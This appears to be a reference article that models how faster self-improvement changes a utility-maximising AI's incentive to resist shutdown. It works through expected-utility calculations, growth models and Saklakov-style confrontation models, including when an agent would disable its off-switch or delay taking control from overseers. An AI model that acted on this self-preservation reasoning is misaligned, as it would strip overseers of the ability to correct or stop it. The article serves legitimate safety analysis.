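# How self-improvement rates shape self-preservation incentives in utility-maximising agents

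## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A utility-maximising agent is a decision-maker, human or artificial, that assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and picks the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average of these numbers, each weighted by how probable the action makes that outcome. Economists developed the idea in the 1940s as a theory of rational choice, and AI safety researchers later used it to reason about what advanced machines would do. Two of their best-known conclusions are that such an agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it achieves nothing more once stopped, and that it has a reason to improve itself. Few people have asked how one conclusion affects the other. The question here is whether an agent that improves faster also has a stronger reason to stay switched on.

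Faster self-improvement gives an agent a stronger incentive to preserve itself in some models but not in others. The intuitive reason to expect a stronger incentive is that a fast improver has more to lose.

### Expected utility and discounting in a small example

Suppose a machine's only goal is to win chess games, and each win is worth one unit of utility. It wins 100 games per time step (a month, say) and runs for at most three steps. Before the second step, and again before the third, there is a 20 per cent chance, called the shutdown risk p, that its owners switch it off for good. The machine is certain to run for the first step, and it reaches the second with probability 0.8 and the third with probability 0.64.

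Most models also let an agent care less about later rewards than about present ones. They do this with a discount factor, γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts for γ times its size, a reward two steps away for γ² times its size, and so on. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient; one with γ close to 0 cares about little except the present. With γ = 0.9, the machine's expected utility if it simply carries on is

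100 + (0.9 × 0.8 × 100) + (0.9² × 0.8² × 100) ≈ 224.

If nobody could switch it off, the sum would be 100 + 90 + 81 = 271. (The numbers in this example are this reference's own.)

The agent and its surroundings together form a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent collects rewards along the way. "Markov" means that the past matters only through the present state. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses such a process to study shutdown. His agent works under human control until either humans shut it down or it takes control, and both outcomes are permanent. After shutdown the agent receives zero reward forever, and arguments about survival depend mostly on this assumption.

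The machine's utility function counts chess wins, so staying on matters only because a stopped machine wins none. A reason to want something because it helps to achieve something else is an instrumental reason. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) distinguishes this from a different mechanism, in which an agent confuses reward with value and comes to treat survival as an end in itself. The instrumental reason might vary with the agent's growth, but there is no particular cause to expect this when survival is an end in itself, because the agent would then have a reason to stay on even if it had nothing left to achieve.

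### Omohundro's argument and Bostrom's

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He assumes little more than that a system has some goal and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best. The system can also alter its own software or hardware. Many alterations would do damage, but a good one, such as a more efficient algorithm, helps with everything the system does afterwards, so the system has a strong motive to look for it.

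In his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro explained why self-improvement should lead to utility maximisation in particular. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting energy without ever becoming better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such flaws, and the limit of that process is an agent that maximises expected utility. Self-preservation follows almost directly. A chess robot can't play chess after someone turns it off, so it assigns very low utility to actions that would allow this and will act to prevent it.

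Omohundro had connected the two drives even more tightly a year before the paper. In the abstract of *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he wrote that self-improvement causes self-preservation, along with drives to efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. In his argument, self-improvement has this effect because it turns a system into a consistent maximiser. A slow improver becomes one later than a fast improver does, but then has the same reason to survive. The word "rate" occurs once in the talk, for the speed at which a system learns, which is another thing the system might improve.

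Max Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a shorter argument that treats survival as part of self-improvement. Tegmark argues that an AI has an incentive to get better hardware, and that shutdown would be "the ultimate hardware degradation". He starts with a machine that improves itself rapidly, but his argument does not depend on the speed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the argument with more care. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For survival the reasoning goes like this. Suppose that an agent has a goal which extends some way into the future. In many scenarios the agent, if it is still around, can then do things that make success more probable. So it has an instrumental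 reason to be around. Bostrom hedges at every step: the goal must reach into the future, the scenarios are "many" rather than all, and agents care about their survival "to some degree". He also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an inner tug. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, and nobody credits them with a drive to do it. (He treats the preservation of an agent's goals as a separate matter, and in a sense a more fundamental one.)

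Bostrom is just as guarded about self-improvement. He says greater intelligence usually helps, but it takes time and effort to acquire, and an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for it. He assigns it a very high value in one special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, gaining a decisive advantage. His argument for that case considers whether the agent gets there first, but doesn't include a variable for how fast it improves from step to step.

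The nearest thing to a rate in Bostrom's paper is in a footnote about resources. Suppose that an agent discounts the future exponentially, while the speed of light limits its resources to polynomial growth (a fixed power of the time elapsed). Exponential discounting eventually outpaces polynomial growth, so the present value of far-off resources shrinks towards zero. Bostrom says the agent will still keep expanding, because the present value of what it gives up to send one more space probe shrinks by the same discount factor. The footnote isn't about survival, but anyone reasoning about survival can make the same mistake it corrects, of applying a rate to only one side of a choice.

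### The incentive is a difference

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent won't necessarily pursue survival just because survival would help it achieve one of its goals. Survival may also damage another goal, such as respecting human preferences, so its usefulness for one goal doesn't show that it serves the agent's goals taken together.

Even for a machine that cares only about chess, there is also a gap between the value of surviving and the value of removing the risk of shutdown. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes a machine that maximises paperclips and will preserve itself if it predicts fewer paperclips in a universe where something destroys it than in one where it keeps working. The corresponding comparison for the chess machine is between certain shutdown after the first step, worth 100 games,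 and certain survival, worth 271, so survival is worth 171 games to it. But the machine's actual choice is between removing the risk of shutdown and leaving it alone. If it leaves the risk alone, it still expects 224 games, so removing the risk gains it only 47.

And it has to pay for them. The cost of resisting, C, is the one-time loss of utility from acting to remove the shutdown risk: resources spent, damage suffered, work disrupted. Let C be half a step's worth of present reward, or 50 games. The self-preservation incentive, Δ, is then

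Δ = expected utility of resisting − expected utility of leaving the risk in place = (271 − 50) − 224 ≈ −3.

The agent does better by resisting if Δ is positive and by leaving the risk alone if Δ is negative. In this case, the machine has no incentive to interfere with its off-switch, even though it stands to lose 171 games.

Saklakov defines the confrontation incentive in the same way, as the value of one policy minus the value of another. Bostrom mentions that formal models define the value of information similarly, as the expected value of the best decisions made with it minus that of the best decisions made without it. Such a difference shows how much an agent can expect while doing nothing about the risk. In Saklakov's model the agent earns a constant reward r per step with no end date, and accepting the risk is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). For a patient agent (γ = 0.99) with a one per cent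 chance of shutdown at each step (p = 0.01), that comes to about 50 steps' worth of reward, half of the 100 it would expect with no risk.

The self-improvement rate, g, is the proportion by which an agent's capability, and with it the reward it can earn, grows per time step; G = 1 + g is the factor by which one step multiplies them. If the chess machine improves at g = 0.5, it wins 100 games in the first step, 150 in the second and 225 in the third. Leaving the risk in place is now worth about 325 games and certain survival about 417. Growth improves both options, but it improves resisting more, so the gap between them widens from 47 games to 93, and Δ rises from −3 to 43. This happens because the risk accumulates, making the machine more likely to miss its third step than its second, and growth adds the most games in the third step.

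That result supports the natural answer only if the machine keeps improving after it resists. If the improvement instead comes from its owners' data centre and stops when the machine resists, resisting yields 271 − 50 = 221, leaving the risk in place still yields 325, and Δ falls to −104. The same growth rate then gives a machine that was nearly indifferent a strong reason to leave the switch alone.

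Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, makes a similar argument without a calculation. He imagines an AI that could eventually build its own industry in space. While it still depends on factories on Earth, it may gain more from cooperation than from conflict, and an early fight would be unusually damaging to it. Later, as it depends less on humans, it becomes less exposed to shutdown even without a fight. On this account, p, C and the reward all change as the agent develops.

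In reality, the agent's goal, its discounting, the shutdown risk p and the cost of resisting C may well change with growth. But if everything changes at once, nobody can tell whether the incentive changed because of growth or because of something that came with it. The question is therefore whether Δ rises or falls when g increases and these four are held fixed. Once that is answered for a given model, one can let p or C vary with growth and see what difference it makes.

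Some models treat time as continuous instead of dividing it into steps. In these models, a discount rate, ρ, replaces γ, a shutdown rate, λ, replaces p, and g becomes a growth rate per unit of time. The table gives each symbol and its value for the chess machine.

| Symbol | Meaning | Chess machine |
|---|---|---|
| g | self-improvement rate: proportional growth of capability and reward per step | 0 or 0.5 |
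| G | growth factor, 1 + g | 1 or 1.5 |
| γ | discount factor: weight of a reward one step later | 0.9 |
| ρ | discount rate in continuous time, where γ = e^(−ρ) | about 0.11 |
| p | shutdown risk: chance per step that overseers switch off an agent that does nothing about it | 0.2 |
| λ | shutdown risk in continuous time, where 1 − p = e^(−λ) | about 0.22 |
| C | cost of resisting, in steps of present reward | 0.5 |
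| Δ | self-preservation incentive, in steps of present reward | −0.03 without growth, 0.43 with it |

### What "stronger" can mean

People who say that some change gives AI systems a stronger incentive to resist shutdown may have any of three claims in mind.

One is that **more agents resist**. Ten chess machines might differ only in their cost of resisting, which rises in steps of 10 games from 10 to 100. Without growth, four of them resist, but at g = 0.5, nine do. The best-known theorems about survival make a similar count, but over goals instead of costs. Saklakov cites a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues that in a broad class of Markov decision processes, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes this line of argument. Such a count doesn't measure how much any single agent would sacrifice to stay on.

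Another is that **an agent gives up more to resist**. The most the chess machine would give up is 47 games without growth and 93 with it. This maximum is always Δ + C, so it depends directly on Δ. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems on shutdown, which show that agents meeting modest-looking conditions often try to prevent the pressing of a shutdown button "even at a cost", and that patience can strengthen the incentive. However, γ represents patience, and a result about γ does not by itself show what happens when g changes.

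The last is that **an agent resists sooner**. Saklakov can ignore timing because nothing in his model changes while the agent waits. If removing the risk is worthwhile at all, it is worth most at the first opportunity, so the agent acts then or not at all. But when growth raises the reward at stake with every step and C stays fixed, an agent with a long future may do best to wait before removing the risk, and faster growth can shorten that wait.

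These claims are not always true together. A chess machine that must give up 20 games to resist will do so at once, whether or not it grows. Growth nearly doubles the number of games it would give up but doesn't change its behaviour. If every machine in a group had to give up more than 93 games to resist, growth would raise the number each would give up by the same amount, and an overseer who watched only their behaviour would see no difference.

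## How growth models represent the rate of self-improvement

The chess machine improved by half at each step, but it had only three steps. For an agent with a long future, it also matters how the growth continues. People who model AI progress have proposed several equations for how capability changes over time. These equations contain no goal and no choice about survival, so the value to an agent of staying switched on has to be modelled separately.

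Take an agent whose reward each year equals its capability, A, which starts at 1. The agent discounts at ρ = 0.05 a year, and nobody is going to switch it off. Surviving is then worth

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) A(t) dt,

summed from now to the end of time, where the factor e^(−ρt) shrinks later rewards. If A stays at 1 forever, V = 1/ρ = 20. (All values of V below are this reference's own calculations.)

### A fixed proportional gain

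In the simplest model, capability grows in proportion to its present level:

dA/dt = gA, which gives A = e^(gt).

An exponential model of self-improvement assumes that an agent's rate of progress is proportional to its capability, so an agent twice as capable makes exactly twice as much progress per year. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares exponential growth to a population of animals that grows in proportion to its size.

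The value of surviving is now 1/(ρ − g). With ρ = 0.05, it is 25 at g = 0.01, 33 at g = 0.02, 100 at g = 0.04 and 1,000 at g = 0.049. Growth cancels part of the discounting, so an agent with g = 0.04 values its future exactly as a non-growing agent with ρ = 0.01 would. The share of V that comes from beyond the first hundred years rises from less than one per cent without growth to 37 per cent at g = 0.04, so the figure of 100 holds only if the agent keeps growing at 4 per cent for centuries.

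With exponential growth, the value of an endless future is finite only if the growth rate g is below the discount rate ρ. Otherwise every future year counts for at least as much as the present one, and the sum is infinite. In a model with discrete time steps, the same condition is γG < 1. The chess machine did not meet this condition, since γG was 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, and its future had a finite value only because it ran for three steps.

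### Capability that becomes infinite at a finite date

Economists often generalise the equation by raising capability to a power:

dA/dt = kA^r.

At r = 0 the agent gains the same amount of capability every year, and at r = 1 its capability grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of improvement, so the growth rate keeps rising. Capability then grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. At r = 2, capability after t years is A = 1/(1 − at), where a is the initial growth rate. With a = 0.05, capability becomes infinite after 20 years.

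Ord uses a model from the economist Charles Jones to explain how r could exceed 1. In the model, progress depends on the number of researchers, and each new idea makes the next one harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, an algorithm that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so progress increases the number of researchers. If the gain from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, r is greater than 1.

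Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, turn this into a test. Let I be capability, and suppose that it always improves at least as fast as aI^p. They prove that if p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite no later than

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)).

A simple growth model sets the rate at which capability C improves to aC^p, where a scales the rate and p determines how strongly it depends on current capability. If a is a positive constant and p is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. With a = 0.05 per year and a starting capability of 1, this takes 20 years for p = 2 and 200 years for p = 1.1. If the rate of improvement never exceeds aC^p with p at or below 1, and a has an upper bound, capability never becomes infinite. One proposal is to estimate p from records that companies already keep, such as power use and benchmark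 scores.

They also show that limits on electrical power, cooling or data bandwidth can rule out a singularity, provided that a more capable system gets at most proportionally more improvement out of the same resources. These limits would not be enough to make V finite, though, because they still allow exponential growth, and exponential growth at a rate at or above ρ makes surviving infinitely valuable.

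Ord doubts that a singularity is as easy to reach as these equations suggest. Improvement comes in cycles, because someone or something has to design, train and test each new system before it can help build the next. He calls the length of a cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a month, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. An equation that gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time then gives doubly exponential growth (an exponential of an exponential), which is extremely fast but finite at every date.

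So a singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. Ord thinks real generation times will stop shrinking well before that, because making chips or training models takes some minimum time.

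The difference between doubly exponential and hyperbolic growth matters a good deal for forecasting AI progress but surprisingly little for V. Doubly exponential growth eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential, including e^(ρt). If it never stops, surviving is infinitely valuable at every discount rate, even though capability is finite on every date. Surviving is also infinitely valuable under the hyperbola 1/(1 − at), which reaches infinity at the finite date t = 1/a. The area under the hyperbola up to that date is infinite, and the discount factor never falls below e^(−ρ/a). Since this bound is positive however impatient the agent is, the discounted area is infinite too.

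If feedback is stronger still, with r greater than 2, capability also becomes infinite at a finite date, but it rises so abruptly that the reward collected by then is finite. At r = 3, that reward, before discounting, is only twice what a non-growing agent would collect by the same date. The agent's total reward would depend on what happens after the singularity, which the equation doesn't cover.

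### Why infinite values break comparisons

If an agent's future is infinitely valuable, its self-preservation incentive Δ is undefined rather than infinite. Suppose one action gives the agent a 90 per cent chance of surviving and another gives it a 10 per cent chance. Ninety per cent of infinity and 10 per cent of infinity are both infinite, so expected utility ranks neither action above the other. Subtracting a finite loss from either action doesn't change this, because infinity minus a million is still infinity. Δ is then infinity minus infinity, which has no definite value.

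If only one of the two actions has any chance of leading to the infinite outcome, the agent should take that action, however small the chance. It would give up any finite amount of utility for even a one-in-a-billion chance. The same infinite value can therefore leave the agent indifferent or give it a preference that no finite loss can change, depending on the alternatives.

One repair is to stop counting reward at some date T. Take an agent that grows at exactly g = ρ, so each year of survival adds one unit of discounted reward. If the safer action gives up 80 more units than the riskier one, it is better only if 0.8T exceeds 80, so T must be more than 100 years away. The choice of action now depends on T, and the growth model gives no basis for setting T. Another repair is to prefer the action whose running total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. This ranks the 90 per cent action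 first, as it should, but the agent would still give up any finite amount of reward for the extra chance of survival.

I would not read an infinite V as a discovery about agents, because the infinity comes entirely from the part of the curve that people who use hyperbolic models typically expect to be wrong. They expect the models to stop matching reality before the singularity, and regard them as successful if they fit a substantial part of the curve before that. Ord isn't sure that anybody in the field believes capability will become infinite.

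### Growth towards a ceiling

The usual reason to expect a model of endless growth to fail is that capability runs into a limit. Ord's possible limits include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, a shortage of training data on some subjects, and the energy of a single star. An agent could expand beyond the solar system, but he notes that this growth would be slow and at most cubic in time. Discounting outpaces such growth, as in Bostrom's footnote about space probes, so V stays finite.

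A simple ceiling model assumes that the agent closes a fixed share g of its remaining distance to a limit K each year:

dA/dt = g(K − A), which gives A = K − (K − 1)e^(−gt).

The value of surviving is then K/ρ − (K − 1)/(ρ + g). With K = 10, it is 20 without growth, 110 at g = 0.05 and about 184 at g = 0.5, and no rate can raise it above 200. Multiplying the rate by ten, from 0.05 to 0.5, adds about 74. Doubling the ceiling K to 20 while leaving the rate at 0.05 adds 100. Once the agent improves reasonably fast, it spends most of its discounted future near the ceiling, so raising the ceiling matters more than reaching it sooner.

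The letter g has a different meaning here from before. An agent at 1 with a ceiling of 10 has a gap of 9 to close, so g = 0.05 means that its capability initially grows by 45 per cent a year. Ord uses a logistic curve instead, which starts out almost exponential and bends as it approaches the limit:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K).

With the same ceiling of 10, surviving is worth about 51 at g = 0.05 and about 161 at g = 0.5. Its value would be infinite at either rate if there were no ceiling.

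Whether there is a ceiling at all can depend on how one measures capability. Ord points out that chess programs improve roughly linearly by the usual ratings, called Elo scores. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of winning, and by that measure the same programs improve exponentially. Suppose a program's strength grows at 5 per cent a year, and it starts level with an opponent that never improves. Set each measure of its success to 1 at the start:

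- If the program's reward is proportional to its strength, V is infinite.
- If the reward rises with the logarithm of strength, as 1 + 0.05t, V is 40.
- If the reward is the share of games it wins, it can at most double, and V is about 28.

The program is the same in all three cases. Saying that an agent's utility is proportional to its capability therefore leaves V undetermined until someone chooses a scale, and the right scale is whatever the agent's goal actually rewards. (A limit on how much utility the agent can get from any amount of capability is a separate matter.)

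The choice of scale also affects the test that Jafari and colleagues propose, although they claim that their estimate of p doesn't depend on how one weights or rescales the benchmark results. Ord's example seems to contradict this claim, because a measure that grows exponentially has p = 1, while its logarithm, which grows linearly, has p = 0. But taking the logarithm doesn't change whether a measure reaches infinity at a finite date.

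### Delay and growing difficulty

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines a ceiling with feedback that takes time to arrive. His variable x measures how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, on a logarithmic scale. It grows according to

dx/dt = b · f(x) · e^Φ.

Here b is baseline research effort (Burtsev writes r), and f(x) shrinks as x approaches a frontier X, because progress gets harder. Φ is the boost AI gives research. It depends on capability τ years earlier, because an improvement helps only after it has passed through testing, training and deployment. Without the boost, and if difficulty rises in the simplest way, x follows exactly the ceiling curve above.

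Whether the feedback amplifies itself depends on a quantity that Burtsev calls the recursive reproduction number:

R = χa/σ.

The gain a is how much an improvement could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is greater than 1, a small lead in capability grows from one development cycle to the next, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. If R is below 1, the lead dies out. Baseline effort doesn't appear in the formula, so more money and researchers speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that an AI system is driving its own improvement.

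Because of the delay τ, a lead can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ, or a factor of R per cycle, however much research effort goes in. With R = 2 and a cycle of half a year, the lead doubles every six months at best. Amplification eventually ends because σ rises without limit as x approaches X, which reduces R to below 1. Burtsev adds that a scientific breakthrough could move the frontier outwards and start another episode.

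He simulates the model with a frontier at 1 and a delay of half a year. The lower threshold, at 0.5, represents artificial general intelligence, and the upper, at 0.8, represents superintelligence. He stresses that the numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts. To apply them to survival, suppose that an agent earns nothing until it crosses the upper threshold, then earns one unit of reward per year.

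| Recursive gain a | Years to lower threshold | Years to upper threshold | V for this agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 15.6 |

Moving from no feedback to a gain of 3 makes surviving about 35 times as valuable, because the reward arrives within 25 years instead of nearly a century from now. Increasing the gain from 6 to 15 raises the value of surviving by only about a third. That value is at most 20 even for an agent that crosses the threshold today, so faster feedback matters most to agents that would otherwise have a long wait.

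### How strong the feedback is now

Measuring an agent's current growth rate would not show which of these models applies. The agents in the next table all start with a capability of 1 and initially grow at 5 per cent a year.

| Type of growth | Capability after t years | After 10 years | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a ceiling of 10 | 10 − 9e^(−t/180) | 1.49 | 38 |
| Linear (r = 0) | 1 + 0.05t | 1.50 | 40 |
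| Quadratic (r = 1/2) | (1 + 0.025t)² | 1.56 | 50 |
| Exponential (r = 1) | e^(0.05t) | 1.65 | infinite |
| Hyperbolic (r = 2) | 1/(1 − 0.05t) | 2.00 | infinite |

After ten years, four of the five are still within about 11 per cent of one another. It is more informative to measure how the speed of improvement responds to capability, which r and p express. Ord accepts such measurements as evidence, but warns that no finite amount of data can settle whether growth will become infinite, since the relationship may change at higher levels of capability.

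*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) attempts to measure, for current AI systems, how much faster algorithms would improve if they were already one per cent more efficient and the supply of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. If the increase is more than one per cent, growth speeds up on its own, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration. If it is less, growth slows unless somebody keeps adding resources.

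Their estimate multiplies three quantities, and acceleration requires the product to exceed 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score over many benchmarks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and estimate that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculate the value needed for the product to reach 1, which is 15 per cent per point. One point is about the difference between Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

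For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, this is about 9 per cent per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but even using it, the product is a little under 0.6. They conclude that feedback was not strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration over this period.

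That is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising. As signs of this, they cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing power spent running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. But they expect that shortages of computing power or data could weaken the feedback. The feedback might also improve AI systems mainly at AI research and similar tasks whose results are easy to check, which would do less for an agent whose goal lies elsewhere.

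If outside resources stayed fixed and the product stayed below 1, at 0.6, algorithmic efficiency would grow only polynomially, and an agent whose reward was proportional to it would have a finite V at every discount rate. But with staff and chips growing, efficiency has tripled each year, a continuous growth rate of about 1.1, or 22 times the discount rate used here. If that growth continued forever, V would be infinite, but only because people kept supplying more staff and chips.

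## A shutdown model with constant reward, and what growth does to it

Saklakov's model includes a decision about shutdown, which the growth equations lack, but it has no growth because the agent earns the same reward r at every step. If we add a growth rate, the incentive to resist shutdown rises with that rate. Growth also affects when the agent resists, and the timing differs considerably from that in Saklakov's original model.

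### The model without growth

At any step, Saklakov's agent can take control from its overseers, which he calls confrontation. Confrontation always succeeds, carries a one-time penalty C and permanently removes the shutdown risk p.

Set r = 1, so that every value is a number of steps' worth of reward. For an agent that never acts, each later reward shrinks by a further factor of γ(1 − p), as it did for the chess machine, so the total is

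V(leave) = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + … = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

An agent that acts now has a future without risk, but its rewards start only at the next step, because acting takes up the present one:

V(act) = −C + γ + γ² + … = −C + γ/(1 − γ).

The incentive Δ is the second value minus the first. It is positive as long as C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

which is therefore the highest cost worth paying. (The chess machine kept its first 100 games and paid C out of them. If Saklakov's agent also kept the present step's reward, every C* below would be higher by exactly one step.)

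With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the agent would sacrifice almost 49 steps of reward to remove a one per cent risk. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, C* is 9 − 5.26 = 3.74. The second agent faces ten times the risk but would give up only about a thirteenth as much to remove it, because it discounts future reward more heavily.

Saklakov proves that Δ rises with γ for all values of p and C. He also shows that an agent would disable its off-switch only if it were patient enough for γ to exceed (1 − √p)/(1 − p), which is about 0.91 when p = 0.01. This holds even if disabling the switch carries no penalty beyond the loss of the present step's reward. In his most extreme example, γ is 0.5 and the overseers have a 50 per cent chance of switching the agent off at every step, yet the agent still does better by leaving the switch alone.

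### Growth acts like extra patience

Now let the reward grow by a factor G at each step, whether or not the agent has removed the risk. (All calculations with growth in this section are this reference's own.) A reward t steps away is G^t times as large as the present one and counts for γ^t of its size, so it is worth (γG)^t. Both series keep their form, with γG wherever γ stood before:

C* = γG/(1 − γG) − 1/(1 − γG(1 − p)).

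An agent with γ = 0.9 that grows at 5 per cent per step compares acting now with never acting exactly as a non-growing agent with γ = 0.945 would. Since Δ rises with γ, it also rises with g. The table gives the values for γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1.

| Growth per step | Value of acting now, before paying C | Value of never acting | C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | 5.26 | 3.74 |
| 1% | 9.99 | 5.50 | 4.49 |
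| 5% | 17.18 | 6.69 | 10.49 |
| 10% | 99.00 | 9.17 | 89.83 |

Growth of 5 per cent nearly doubles the value of a secure future but adds only about a quarter to the value of a risky one. As with the chess machine, growth adds most to the later steps, which an agent facing the risk is least likely to reach. Such an agent has a 12 per cent chance of still running after 20 steps.

When growth reaches about 11.1 per cent, γG equals 1, so the secure future has infinite value and C* has no upper bound. The risky future is still worth only 10 steps at that rate, because the risk of shutdown reduces the expected value of later rewards as discounting does. Its value becomes infinite at about 23.5 per cent. Between these two rates, the agent would give up any finite amount of reward to remove the risk. Above the higher rate, both futures have infinite value, so Δ is undefined.

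Patient agents respond far more strongly to growth. For the agent with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, growth of half a per cent per step raises C* from 48.75 to about 130, and growth of one per cent raises it to about 9,900. The agent with γ = 0.5 and p = 0.5 has to grow by more than 17 per cent per step before it would act at all. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how close growth brings γG to 1, and the growth rate alone is a poor guide to it.

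In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence their own shutdown. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Suppose it is modestly patient and would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Then it would also give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering 101 at the second.

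Growth changes how many facts the agent would lose by shutting down, but not those preferences. If the agent always trades later facts for earlier ones at that rate, and has grown enough to expect 202 facts at the second step, it would give up 100 earlier facts to stay on. Thornley's proof doesn't include growth, but a fast improver with ordinary patience can give up as many facts to stay on as a slow improver that is very patient.

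A higher level of capability doesn't have this effect. If the agent's reward doubles today and then stays constant, acting and not acting both double in value, so C*, measured in steps of present reward, doesn't change. Expecting the reward to double later does have the effect, because later steps then count for more relative to the present one.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds the same cancellation in a model of bargaining. Humans and an AI divide a stock of resources, and the AI's capability is the amount it produces per unit. Mohseni asks whether an AI that doesn't care about humans would accept any division that leaves both sides better off than having no dealings with each other. The answer depends on how much the AI needs humans but not on its capability, because greater capability raises what the AI gains from cooperating and what it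 would produce alone in the same proportion.

Capability does matter in one part of Mohseni's model, the loss humans can impose on the AI if bargaining fails. He measures this loss relative to what the AI can produce, so the relative loss shrinks towards zero unless the loss itself grows as fast as the AI does. His result depends on the level of capability and doesn't include a growth rate. But an agent that expects to grow can foresee its future capability, and if it expects the relative loss to shrink, it has a reason to put off incurring it.

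### Why a growing agent may wait

Saklakov's agent acts at the first opportunity or never, because nothing changes while it waits. In a footnote, he notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could raise the chance of success or lower the cost, for instance because the agent becomes more capable.

Growth in the reward is enough to create this problem, even if success is certain and C never changes. Write W for the value of a secure future, γG/(1 − γG), which is 17.18 for the agent with γ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and 5 per cent growth. Acting now is worth W − C. If the agent waits one step, it collects the present reward of 1. With probability 1 − p it is still running at the next step, when a secure future is worth GW. Waiting one step is therefore worth

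1 + γ(1 − p)(GW − C).

Acting now is better than waiting one step if

C(1 − γ(1 − p)) < W(1 − γG(1 − p)) − 1.

This agent acts at once only if 0.19C < 1.57, that is, if C is below about 8.26. Without growth, the condition reduces to C < C*, so Saklakov needs only one threshold.

When C = 9, which is below the C* of 10.49, acting now is better than never acting, but waiting one step is better still, by 0.14. Waiting reduces the expected, discounted cost from 9 to 7.29, because the agent incurs it later and avoids it entirely if the overseers switch it off first. The agent also collects one more step of reward, which brings the total benefit of the delay to 2.71. However, the delay also lowers the value of a secure future from 17.18 to 14.61, a loss of 2.57, because that future begins a step later and may never begin.

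After one step the agent's reward is 1.05, so a cost of 9 amounts to 8.57 steps of its reward at that time. After two steps it amounts to 8.16, which is below 8.26, and the agent acts. (It needs to look only one step ahead, because the cost keeps shrinking relative to the reward. Once acting becomes better than waiting, it stays better.)

| Plan, for C = 9 | Expected utility at the start |
|---|---|
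| Act now | 8.18 |
| Act after one step | 8.32 |
| Act after two steps | 8.37 |
| Act after three steps | 8.36 |
| Never act | 6.69 |

The agent gains only about 2 per cent by waiting for the best moment instead of acting at once. The delay matters more to its overseers, because it creates a 19 per cent chance that they switch the agent off before it acts.

If C is above 10.49, acting now is worse than never acting, so the agent in Saklakov's model would never act. A growing agent still plans to act eventually. At C = 20, acting now would leave it 9.5 steps worse off than never acting. But if it is still running after 19 steps, C will amount to less than 8.26 steps of its reward by then, and it will act. This plan is worth 6.81 at the start, slightly more than the 6.69 from leaving the risk in place forever. Calculating Δ by comparing only "act now" with "never act" would therefore give a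 large negative number for an agent that plans to resist.
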